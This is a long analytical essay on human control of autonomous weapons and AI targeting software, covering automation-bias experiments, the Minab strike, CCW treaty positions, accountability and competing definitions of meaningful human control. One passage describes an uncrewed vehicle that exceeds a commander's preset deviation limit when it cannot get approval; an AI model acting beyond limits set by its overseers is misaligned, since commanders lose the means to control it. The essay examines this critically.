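The West Point task was easier than reviewing a real target. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas users of a system like Maven may see its recommendation first. In the rounds used to measure automation bias, participants could also find the right answer in the picture. The study left out of that measure the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was hidden and participants could not verify the advice. A reviewer at Minab with only old imagery would have been in much the same position as participants in those harder rounds.

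In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave them randomly generated advice. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in most cases. The participants were civilians in a simulation and could not look at the images again, so the result does not predict how often trained officers would defer. Together with the West Point study, it suggests that people resist bad advice much better when they can check it.

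### How routine use changes the standard

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, has studied what happens when limited human control becomes routine. In *Practice-based and public-deliberative normativity* (2023), Bode argues that engineers who design weapons, operators who use them and instructors who train crews help set standards for human control, as diplomats and lawyers do, by shaping what armed forces regard as normal and appropriate. Bode calls such a shared expectation a norm, which can exist without any law or formal decision.

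Air defence is Bode's main example. As armed forces automated these weapons, operators spent more of their time monitoring a screen and might have only seconds to intervene. Designers built later systems around this smaller role, and instructors taught it to new crews. Bode argues that, after decades, many governments treat this role as an acceptable form of human control, although they never met to decide that it was enough.

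Established practice can then limit what a new rule may require. The United States objects to "meaningful human control", and Wood objects to direct control of every attack. Both treat the use of weapons already in service as evidence of what is acceptable, which is the process Bode describes.

Governments may also have good reasons for accepting this practice in air defence. The concern Bode raises is most serious when the practice spreads to planned attacks and nobody reassesses whether so little supervision is enough.

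Targeting software could change expectations in the same way. If commanders bypass warnings about old data in one campaign and suffer no consequences, staff may treat the warnings as optional in the next. Planners could then design a system such as Britain's Digital Targeting Web around the procedure that skips them, while the written policy stays the same. There is no evidence yet that this has happened with Maven. Checking would require records from several campaigns, and the Pentagon has not released its findings on a single strike.

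### What a human's presence achieves

The Minab strike would probably have satisfied a rule that required only a person's approval. So would the reported use of Lavender, whether officers spent 20 seconds on each target or followed a careful procedure with a low threshold. Somebody could have refused in each case, but the power to refuse does not appear to have given the approver reliable knowledge of who or what the weapon would hit.

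Human approval is still worth having. When the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves, they resisted most of the AI's wrong advice within seconds, whereas a weapon that chose its own targets would have had nobody to resist its mistakes. The experiments therefore support keeping a person where that person has independent evidence and the training to use it. They give much less support to adding a final human approval when the earlier stages all rely on the same database.

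Approving one strike also does nothing to correct the next unless somebody investigates what went wrong. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing tasks. He considers the lack of checks afterwards a bigger risk than whether a human or a machine decides. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) investigated early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Cohen's sources say that after Minab, Central Command shared what investigators had learned with only a handful of officers while other commanders were still approving strikes on Iran.

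## Does existing law already require human control, and what would a binding principle add?

International humanitarian law already requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. The law is unclear about when they must make that judgment, and few governments read it as requiring a person to approve every engagement. Only a treaty could settle the question for all states and let rivals accept the same limits together. National law could address much of the concern about governments rewriting their own policies and about who is accountable for a bad strike. The argument from human dignity depends on a moral view that many people do not share.

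### How each side reads the law

Both sides in the treaty talks accept that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on people, but they disagree about how much human involvement this requires.

Those who think existing law already contains a strong requirement for human control start with Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Proportionality likewise depends on someone's expectations of civilian harm and military advantage. The ICRC concludes that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution all presuppose human judgment about the particular circumstances. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, the ICRC thinks such judgment is possible only if the weapon's targets, area and operating time are strictly limited. It also holds that existing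 law already forbids weapons whose effects users cannot understand or predict.

The United States has not joined the protocol and relies on its own law-of-war manual, which assigns the same duties to "combatants". The US paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) accepts that these duties do not bind machines, but describes existing law as a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. It compares autonomous weapons with mines. A commander who expects tanks to come through a mountain pass may lay anti-tank mines there without knowing which tank will set one off. An autonomous weapon guarding the pass can be lawful on the same basis if it reliably selects military targets, and if the commander takes feasible precautions and judges that the risk to civilians is not excessive. On this reading, lawfulness depends on the commander's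 assessment before activation and the weapon's performance afterwards, and nobody has to approve each strike.

Russia takes a similar view. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, says that Russia accepts human responsibility for lethal force but thinks each state should decide its own "forms and methods" of control. China links human control more closely to legal compliance. According to the institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China holds that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to comply with humanitarian law.

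In May 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the Group of Governmental Experts, asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target. Varella (2025) recorded the answers in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said it did not. Human Rights Watch came closest to saying that it did, arguing that the person using the weapon must weigh civilian harm at the time of a specific attack. Britain acknowledged that the law does not expressly require human control but called it essential for compliance. Australia likewise described control as a means of compliance, not a separate duty. Austria, citing Article 57, argued that human control was close to existing rules, but the American delegation replied that neither treaties nor custom contained such a rule.

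The American reading is more convincing on that narrow point. None of the three duties lists control of a weapon as a separate requirement, and navies have used automatic defensive guns for decades without it becoming the general view that each shot fired without human approval was unlawful. But this doesn't show that existing law is sufficient, because a commander has to make a judgment at some point and the law doesn't settle how long before the strike that can be.

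### One attack or ten

Uncertainty about what counts as a single attack affects how many civilian deaths a commander may accept. Suppose an autonomous weapon will search a valley for tanks to destroy, and intelligence suggests that it will find ten. Nine are in empty fields, but the tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill 15 civilians. If the ten strikes form one attack, a commander might conclude that destroying ten tanks justifies those deaths. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh 15 deaths against a single tank, which is much harder to defend.

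The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It would let the commander consider several strikes together only if they belong to one finite operation, such as destroying the radars of a single air-defence network. The United States says that one firing may be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. Even on the American view, the commander must take feasible precautions, which might include keeping the weapon away from the flats. But two officers following the law in good faith could still disagree about the tenth tank.

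### The 2019 guiding principles

In 2019 the members of the CCW agreed on some common language by adopting eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, and accountability cannot pass to a machine. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) noted that states had finalised ten of the eleven a year earlier and added only principle (c), under which interaction between people and machines may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life.

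The principles therefore support human responsibility without settling whether anyone must approve a target. A commander who sets a drone's limits in advance and a pilot who confirms each target could both claim to follow them. Russia bases its case against new rules on the principles. The United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

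The principles are also not law. They appear in an annex to a meeting report, and CCW members take on new obligations only by agreeing to be bound by a protocol. France and Germany later presented the principles as a "political declaration". Article 36 criticised the new label, which did not make them binding. The United States has since resisted firmer wording. In March 2026 its delegates refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

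### The limits of a weapons review

Governments that consider existing law sufficient rely heavily on the weapons review. A review can stop a weapon that cannot distinguish a tank from a bus, but it cannot add a requirement that the law lacks. If the law does not require anyone to approve a target, a reviewer has no legal ground to reject a weapon merely because it attacks without that approval.

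A review also depends on the quality of its evidence. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that states cannot meet their Article 36 duty without examining design choices such as the training data, because a system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets. But according to Lawfare's account of American working papers, the United States has maintained that humanitarian law does not itself require rigorous testing, although testing helps to implement it.

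Software also changes after the review. An engineer can retrain a recognition model overnight, and the new version may make different mistakes. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the talks, recommended reviewing a weapon under modification for legal problems caused by the change, but only as good practice. The Cove says it is an open question whether a military must review a decision-support system again when somebody updates, retrains or replaces its underlying model.

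Each government reviews its own weapons, and the protocol does not require it to publish the result. A state can therefore approve a weapon that its neighbours would reject, and they may never learn why. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, said in September 2026 that it would conduct reviews in line with its own obligations.

### Would a treaty make the law clearer?

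The first reason for a binding principle is that states disagree about what the law requires, and one government's interpretation does not bind the others. A treaty could specify, for example, what counts as an attack or how long a weapon may search before a person must reassess.

The United States doubts that a treaty built around human control would bring clarity. Its delegates told the May 2025 meeting that governments already understand "human control" in different ways, and that making it a single standard would leave more room for interpretation. South Korea shared this concern. In 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense that negotiating a treaty amid "fundamental divergences" was likely to fail, and that states should first clarify how existing rules apply.

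Turkey's position in September 2026 gives the objection some support. Turkey was willing to accept references to human judgment and control as long as they added nothing to existing law. If other governments took the same view, they could all endorse "control" without changing how they use weapons.

Supporters reply that a treaty need not rely on that word. At the May 2025 meeting, the group Article 36 described "meaningful human control" as shorthand that needs specific obligations to give it substance. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the draft's first five prohibitions largely repeated existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed two additions so that the text would do more than restate the law. One would ban autonomous weapons that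 are triggered by the presence of people or that use people as their target profile. The other would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

That second rule shows what a treaty can add. Existing law lets an army attack a civilian bus while it carries soldiers, but the bus regains its protection once it returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon launched while the soldiers are aboard might strike after that protection has returned. Today the user has to predict whether that will happen. The ICRC's rule would bar the user from setting the weapon to target buses at all. States could apply the rule without agreeing on a definition of control.

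The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines is a precedent for such a rule. It exempted mines from its ban if they became harmless an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018) cited this as evidence of long-standing legal concern about weapons outside human control. It equally supports the view that general principles were not enough, because states had to write a specific rule with a time limit.

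A treaty requiring human control could undermine the view that existing law already requires it, because a government outside the treaty could argue that the treaty would otherwise have been unnecessary. Drafters could reduce this risk with a clause preserving existing obligations. On balance, legal uncertainty is a good reason for a treaty, provided that the treaty contains detailed rules. National legislation is not a substitute, because it settles the law for only one country.

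### A rule that governments cannot easily rewrite

A policy restrains officials only as long as their superiors want it to. The Pentagon can waive its senior review of autonomous weapons, and Britain replaced an assurance of constant human control with looser wording within five years. Supporters of binding law want changes to the rules to be slower and more public, especially in wartime, when the temptation to relax them is greatest.

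Governments can leave treaties too, as the recent departures from the landmine ban show, but a state that leaves the CCW or one of its protocols must give a year's notice. If it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, its obligations generally continue until the conflict is over. A government therefore could not drop a CCW protocol on human control in the middle of a war when the enemy started jamming its drones.

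Permanence is a drawback if the rule turns out to be wrong. Software may become much better at recognising protected people, or a limit that seems safe today may prove too loose. States can amend treaties, as they did in 1996 when they revised the CCW's protocol on mines, 16 years after adopting it. A defence ministry would consider that pace far too slow for AI. This objection applies most to numerical limits and technical definitions, and less to a general duty whose details states could update in an annex.

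But none of this requires an international agreement. A statute also stops a defence ministry from rewriting the rule by itself. In the United States, a statute may be more durable than a treaty, since presidents have withdrawn from arms-control treaties without a vote in Congress but cannot repeal a statute on their own. Durability is therefore at least as good a reason for national law as for a treaty. Under a treaty, though, other governments can object to a breach or a withdrawal.

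### Who answers for a strike that nobody chose?

Human Rights Watch (2019) argued that fully autonomous weapons would leave a gap in individual criminal responsibility. The most serious war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, its commander may not have known it would do so, and the engineer who wrote the software years earlier may never have heard of the operation. The weapon has no intentions and cannot stand trial. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots maintains in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

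Russia's answer is command responsibility. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have alerted them, and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. This would apply to a colonel who does nothing despite knowing that a drone crew skips its safety checks. It applies poorly to a malfunction, because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a breach.

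Prosecutors would not always need that doctrine. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians is directly responsible for that decision, as someone would be for firing rockets at random into a town. The gap is narrower than campaigners often suggest. It arises when a commander tests the weapon and sets sensible limits, but the weapon fails in a way nobody foresaw. Human decisions leave a similar gap, since an officer who makes honest checks and then approves a strike based on false intelligence may have committed no crime either.

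State responsibility covers more of these cases. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation if it violates the law. Victims don't need to prove that a particular officer was guilty, but they need somewhere to bring a claim and evidence to support it, which the attacking state usually holds. The families of the children killed in Minab were still waiting for the American findings nine months later.

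Requiring a person to approve each target would give investigators an obvious suspect, who may not be the person at fault. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) imagines a decision-support system that classifies a hospital as a command centre. The commander accepts its recommendation under time pressure, the analyst cannot inspect the data behind it, and the programmer is far from the war. The article warns that placing the whole burden on the last person in the chain makes them liable for outcomes they could not realistically predict or prevent.

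A better rule would assign responsibility earlier and at more than one point. Just Security divides control among the developers who choose the data, the commanders who set the mission's limits and the operators who watch and abort. A law could require a named official to answer for each of those decisions. The United States says autonomous weapons could improve accountability because they can automatically log what they did and flag unusual uses for investigators, but these logs help victims only if someone independent can read them.

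National law can provide most of this accountability by assigning duties, requiring records and creating offences for reckless use. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that autonomous weapons can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they cause, but training and discipline inside one army could reduce that effect without a treaty. An international rule becomes necessary when the victims are foreign and their government wants the attacker's records. A treaty would therefore add little to accountability unless it obliged states to investigate and disclose.

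### Can rivals hold back together?

An army that keeps requiring human approval may fear losing to one that does not. If both promise to keep the requirement, each has less reason to loosen it first. A national law cannot provide this reassurance because it does not bind the enemy.

Whether a promise to keep human approval works depends on what each side wants most. If two rivals would both prefer that everyone keep it, and would drop it only from fear that the other will, a credible promise may be enough. If each would rather drop approval while the other keeps it, both gain by cheating, and a promise without inspection does little. Air combat between uncrewed aircraft may resemble the second case. Attacks on people in towns may be closer to the first, since an army gains less from skipping a short check and risks killing civilians or its own soldiers.

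Software is much harder to inspect than missiles. The same drone can wait for approval with one program installed and choose its own targets with another. An inspector would have to examine the code, confirm that every other drone runs the same version, and make sure nobody installs an update after the visit. Governments are unlikely to allow this, partly because the code could reveal how to deceive the weapon. Turkey said at the talks in September 2026 that the draft report should not require anyone to share source code, proprietary technology or training data.

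Treaty drafters can avoid part of the problem by regulating what outsiders can observe. Investigators may be able to tell from wreckage, video and witnesses whether an autonomous weapon struck people or tanks, and whether it operated in a city. They would find it much harder to establish that an operator spent 30 seconds looking at a screen. A treaty could require weapons to keep secure records of who approved what, but the state that owns the weapon could withhold or falsify them.

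Some weapons treaties work without inspectors, including the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. But most armies could give up such lasers without losing much, whereas they expect autonomy to bring a large advantage, so the protocol is only weak evidence that a binding principle on human control would work without inspections.

The absence of major powers is a greater problem for the mutual-commitment argument than for any other. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control in March 2026, but the United States and Russia opposed new binding rules. A treaty without them could not stop either from relaxing human control first. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants willing states to proceed anyway, to protect civilians and to defend the idea that rules can address international problems. These states could agree on what the law should mean, limit their own forces and make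 it awkward for allies to depart from the standard. Those benefits are real, but they do not include mutual restraint between rivals. The mutual-commitment argument favours a treaty in principle, but how well a treaty works in practice depends on who joins and how much of their conduct others can see.

### Weapons that might spare civilians

A rule that blocks a more precise weapon could lead to more deaths. The United States gives the example of an army that wants to keep enemy forces out of an area and could lay a minefield or shell the approach with artillery, both of which can be lawful. An autonomous weapon that recognises enemy forces might harm fewer civilians than either. The United States argues that using it could then count as an extra precaution, whereas campaigners fear that such weapons would put civilians at greater risk.

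The ICRC instead asks whether the army could feasibly have used a weapon that let a person intervene before the strike or warn civilians. If so, the duty of precaution may require that weapon, and the autonomous weapon's speed does not justify choosing it. The disagreement is partly about which alternatives are available. An army that can choose only between unguided shells and an autonomous drone has a stronger case for using the autonomous drone than an army that could send a remotely piloted one.

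Russia argues in the talks that well-designed autonomous weapons can reduce civilian harm, but evidence from real wars does not yet settle the question. The Lieber Institute reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, with casualties up 120 per cent on the previous year. These figures undermine the claim that newer drones automatically protect civilians. They are weak evidence about fully autonomous weapons, since people flew many of those drones and chose the victims.

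The ICRC argues that states should act before the evidence is complete. In its view, some of the most effective weapons bans came before armies had widely developed or used the weapon, beginning with a ban on certain exploding bullets in 1868. Early bans are easier to agree on because fewer armies depend on the weapon, but they also make it harder to discover any good the weapon would have done. A narrow ban that prohibited autonomous weapons from targeting people but allowed them against tanks and missiles would reduce this drawback. Software recognises such objects more reliably than it recognises fighters, so the weapons most likely to spare lives would mostly remain lawful.

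### The argument from dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They hold that killing a person is a grave moral act, and that somebody should recognise the victim as a human being and take responsibility for the decision. They argue that a weapon that matches a body to a target profile reduces the person to a set of measurements. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, expressed this view when he called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", as reported by Fox News.

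The Martens Clause may give the argument a basis in law. The clause, which appears in several treaties on war, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners can argue that autonomous killing goes against both. But governments disagree about whether the clause forbids anything by itself, and Russia cites it as another reason why existing law is enough.

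Critics answer that war has never given its victims this kind of recognition. An artillery crew cannot see the people its shells will kill, and a soldier who dies in a bombardment gains nothing from a human having fired the gun. Seeing the victims does not always prevent terrible conduct either. Russian pilots flying drones on fibre-optic cables have real-time video and can abort at any moment, yet they have deliberately attacked civilians in what the Lieber Institute describes as a "human safari". If an autonomous weapon killed fewer innocent people, insisting on a human decision would cause more innocent deaths for the sake of a principle the victims might not share.

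Defenders of the dignity argument can accept that human soldiers commit atrocities. They would reply that the pilots in Ukraine could have refused and deserve blame because they did not, whereas nobody could blame a drone for failing to refuse. The comparison with artillery is harder to answer. One reply is that the crew's commander chose a particular place to attack, while an autonomous weapon picks out people who fit a description. The argument will not persuade anyone who sees no moral difference between the two.

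It is also unclear who makes the decision that troubles people. An advocacy paper by the ICRC (2026) lists the ethical dilemma of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". In its legal paper, the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Both statements can be true if the person decides to attack and the machine determines who dies. But a critic can reasonably say that the machine decides nothing and that the person who released it bears all the moral responsibility.

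Even if it succeeds, the dignity argument supports only a ban on weapons that target people. Nobody owes moral recognition to a missile or an unoccupied radar, though a crewed tank is a harder case. The ban can also be justified without appealing to dignity, because a weapon's sensors may miss a surrender. Governments that reject the dignity argument could still support the ban for that reason.

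## What would count as meaningful human control?

A person has meaningful control of an attack if they know enough to judge it, can change what happens, and have time to do both. Most proposed definitions include these elements, but they differ on whether the person must still be able to stop the weapon after launch. The answer determines whether many weapons already in service would meet the standard. Attempts to reduce the standard to a number have either measured only one element or allowed a high score on one to offset a serious failure in another.

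### Where the term came from

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) put the term into the debate in response to British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, had promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine described a drone that attacked on the basis of its own sensors, and concluded that this would be "entirely legal" if the system properly applied the law. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, and argued that this was not enough. It proposed three requirements:

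- Information: the operator and planners know about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- Action: an operator takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but the group held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, later noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its selection and engagement of targets, or each attack. A government can control a weapon by testing it and locking its settings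 without knowing what it will hit in a particular attack.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not in control. They added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people must be able to intervene in time.

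### What a person must know, do and have time for

DiNapoli collects several other definitions, including those of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish add six dimensions of control that a NATO research team developed. Both work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, but their paper is not official policy.

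| Proposal | Must know | Must be able to | Must have time to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Target area, reason for the target, aims, effects | Start the attack by a positive action | Consider each attack that needs it |
| ICRAC, 2014 | The full situation in the target area, including changes since planning | Suspend or abort the attack rapidly | Deliberate on the target and the likely harm |
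| CNAS, 2015 | Enough about the target, weapon and context to act lawfully | Make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon | No separate requirement |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Outcome sought, technology, context | Judge, act and potentially intervene | Do so before it is too late |
| NATO team | The situation, the system and how it will behave | Choose freely and change the system's behaviour, live or in advance | Process information, decide and take effect |

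The Minab strike would fail on the knowledge requirement alone, because the people who approved it apparently did not know that the building was a school. A missile that nobody can call back after launch would fail ICRAC's test but could meet the CNAS definition, which Horowitz co-wrote.

ICRAC's demand for full awareness is very strict. Artillery crews rarely have such awareness, so much ordinary warfare would fail the test along with autonomous weapons. The NATO team treats its dimensions as matters of degree. This is more realistic and helps to compare two systems, but it does not establish how much control is enough.

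Boardman and McNeish also describe "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. That person may have a formal role in the approval process but lack the time, understanding or power to affect the result.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, took a different approach by asking how a machine's behaviour must be connected to people for those people to control it. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Under this theory, people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who would brake for a child is acting from such a process. A hypnotised driver might also brake, but the process would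 belong to somebody else.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines, which Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, summarise:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons.
- Tracing: its outcomes lead back to a person who understood what it could do.

A weapon fails the tracking condition if it would continue an attack that the people responsible for it would have good reason to stop. The anti-tank weapon that mistakes a rescue bulldozer for a tank fails because it would attack whether or not a rescue was under way. Adding a supervisor helps only if that person can notice the mistake and stop the attack. A system with a human in the loop can also fail. At Minab, the presence of a school was a decisive reason not to strike, but the database, software and reviewers together did not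 respond to it.

The tracing condition rules out a weapon that nobody involved properly understands, even if it usually works. Suppose a company trains recognition software on desert images and an army installs it in a drone for use in towns. The engineers do not know about the new use and the commander does not know the software's limits, so if the drone hits an ambulance, nobody in the chain understood what it might do in a town. Naming the operator as responsible would not solve this, because the operator would still lack that knowledge.

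Neither condition requires someone to watch the weapon. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles over empty sea could meet both if it reliably attacks what the crew wants it to attack and the crew understands its limits. In some cases the conditions are more permissive than a rule requiring human approval, and in others they are stricter.

The main weakness of the tracking and tracing conditions is that they leave "relevant" reasons undefined. A commander may want tanks destroyed quickly while the law requires delay to protect civilians, and somebody must specify which reason should prevail. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific, actionable theory. Lawyers and engineers would still have to turn tracking and tracing into duties and tests.

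### DiNapoli's test

DiNapoli offers a more practical version, meant to replace the "loop" terminology. He objects to that terminology partly because it draws attention to the last person in the process and away from the designers. In 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli also dislikes describing people by their position around a machine, because war is a human activity and the machine should remain a tool.

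DiNapoli's baseline test is that control is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape a system's outcomes. Applying it involves these steps:

1. Check understanding. The level required depends on the job. A soldier who fires a mortar need not know Newtonian physics, but an army should not issue a mortar that its designers don't understand. If an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and its developers cannot explain how it produces the list, the analyst's control is illusory, however careful the request.
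2. Check the ability to shape outcomes. The means may vary with the risk. A father may only give his child instructions on a park path, but take her hand to cross a busy road.
3. Look for control in design and testing, where people set limits on the system and check that it follows its operators' intentions.
4. Look for control in operation, where a person takes part in the decision and has real power to change it.
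5. Look for control in oversight, where a person monitors the system as a whole and corrects it, without necessarily reviewing every target.
6. Weigh the three phases together. Less human involvement in one requires more in another.

The C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, can count as under meaningful human control in its automatic mode because people programmed and tested it carefully. DiNapoli therefore rejects definitions that require humans to be able to intervene in every case. He considers them too narrow and inconsistent with what states already do.

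DiNapoli would apply the test to all AI used in targeting, including software that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover. In a 2020 demonstration, one American system compiled sensor data, another recognised threats and generated coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. None of the three was a weapon system, so the directive did not govern them. Closing that gap is the proposal's main practical benefit, because DiNapoli believes that the Pentagon already meets the standard for weapons, though not under that name.

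Testing can make up for a lack of supervision when a gun fires only at incoming shells, but this trade-off between phases is harder to accept for other weapons. The test for meaningful human control sets no minimum level of control during operation, even when people are the targets. The ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for minimal or no control while a weapon selects and attacks targets. Oversight during operation can also come too late. In DiNapoli's example, a supervisor corrects some drones in a swarm after learning that they have acted against her intentions, which may protect the next victims but not the first.

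One of DiNapoli's examples also seems to count against his test. He imagines an autonomous Reaper drone that follows a group of fighters through a city and strikes lawfully, killing several civilians. If it had waited one more block, it might have killed none. He uses the case to show why war needs human mercy. But if the designers understood the drone and tested it thoroughly, the drone could pass his test, which lets design make up for a missing operator. To prevent that strike, the test would have to require a person in the operation phase.

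### Judgment, involvement and command

Boardman and McNeish list five adjectives and nine nouns that people use to describe the human role, which can be paired to make 45 phrases. The noun specifies what people contribute. "Control" implies an effect on the outcome, whereas "judgment" is a mental act that can end before launch, and "involvement" could mean any part in the process. The adjective affects how much people must contribute. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum, while "appropriate" allows the amount to vary, and somebody has to decide what is appropriate.

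To see the differences, suppose a commander sends a drone to spend two hours destroying military trucks along a road, and nobody can contact it after launch.

| Standard | Would the drone pass? |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, Article 36 version | No, if it makes several attacks that each need timely consideration |
| Meaningful human control, DiNapoli version | Possibly, if people understand it and have tested it thoroughly |
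| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | Possibly, if it passes review and the commander makes an informed decision |
| Context-appropriate human involvement (Britain) | Possibly, if officials accept its preset limits as sufficient |
| Meaningful human command | Possibly, if it can act reliably within the commander's intent |

The Group of Governmental Experts has adopted a compromise phrase in its negotiations, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase includes "control", the word campaigners want, but "context-appropriate" gives militaries flexibility, so its effect would depend on the detailed rules around it.

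"Meaningful human command" moves further away from direct control. Hepworth and colleagues define control as directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene, and argue that this conflicts with autonomy. They propose that commanders direct machines through mission command instead.

The paper's main example is an uncrewed vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before making any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a communications dead zone, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander later approves the decision, which the paper treats as a success.

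The decision was probably right for the patient, but a commander who limits a weapon may need that limit to hold when communications fail. If an armed drone could leave its permitted area when its software calculated that doing so served the mission, the commander would have lost one of the few means of controlling it. Devitt's earlier version of meaningful human command avoids this problem better because it relies on well-bounded instructions, inspired by the advance directives patients use to set out their wishes for medical care.

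Hepworth and colleagues also want accountability to rest on the controls and norms of a whole military unit. That reflects how armies work, and could hold accountable planners and trainers whom a narrow investigation would miss. But a treaty or statute using their standard would need to specify who answers for particular decisions, because shared responsibility could otherwise mean that nobody is held responsible.

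### Why the United States resists "control"

The American objection is partly about what "control" means. DiNapoli notes that a 2018 US working paper repeatedly referred to "manual control", as if control meant physically operating the weapon. In 2024 the United States told the UN that the key issue was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It proposed ensuring that they do through practical steps in design, development and deployment.

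DiNapoli suggests that a military can make a machine carry out human intentions only by controlling it. His definition leaves little to dispute, and he thinks the United States could accept the word "control" and influence its meaning.

American officials still have a practical reason to be cautious. Most of the definitions DiNapoli collected include an ability to intervene, and weapons such as fire-and-forget missiles don't allow intervention after launch. If Washington accepted "control" in DiNapoli's broad sense, other governments could later argue that it had accepted the stricter sense, which requires an ability to intervene. A treaty could reduce that risk by defining the term, but governments would have to settle their disagreement over intervention to write the definition.

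### Is the term too vague for law?

Some states and scholars object that meaningful human control is too ambiguous for law. Article 36 has itself called the term a "placeholder", and its *Human control and autonomous weapons* explains that the details were left open to encourage discussion and agreement.

Vagueness alone does not disqualify a legal standard. Armies must take "all feasible precautions", proportionality has no formula, and courts in many countries ask whether somebody behaved as a reasonable person would. DiNapoli cites the law professor Charlie Trumbull's argument that such ambiguity can suit states with advanced militaries, because it leaves them some discretion and lets later practice clarify the rule.

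But proportionality is more definite than the bare phrase "meaningful human control". A commander applying it knows to compare expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, even if the answer is disputed. Governments still disagree about what a person must control and whether that person must be able to intervene. Proportionality also has decades of military manuals, training and court decisions behind it. A new standard would initially depend on what armed forces did, and Bode's work on air defence shows how routine practice can lower expectations.

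A crime must be defined more precisely than a general duty. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the expected harm was "clearly excessive". A treaty on human control could likewise place a broad duty on states while reserving prosecution for obvious failures, such as knowingly assigning an untrained operator to approve targets.

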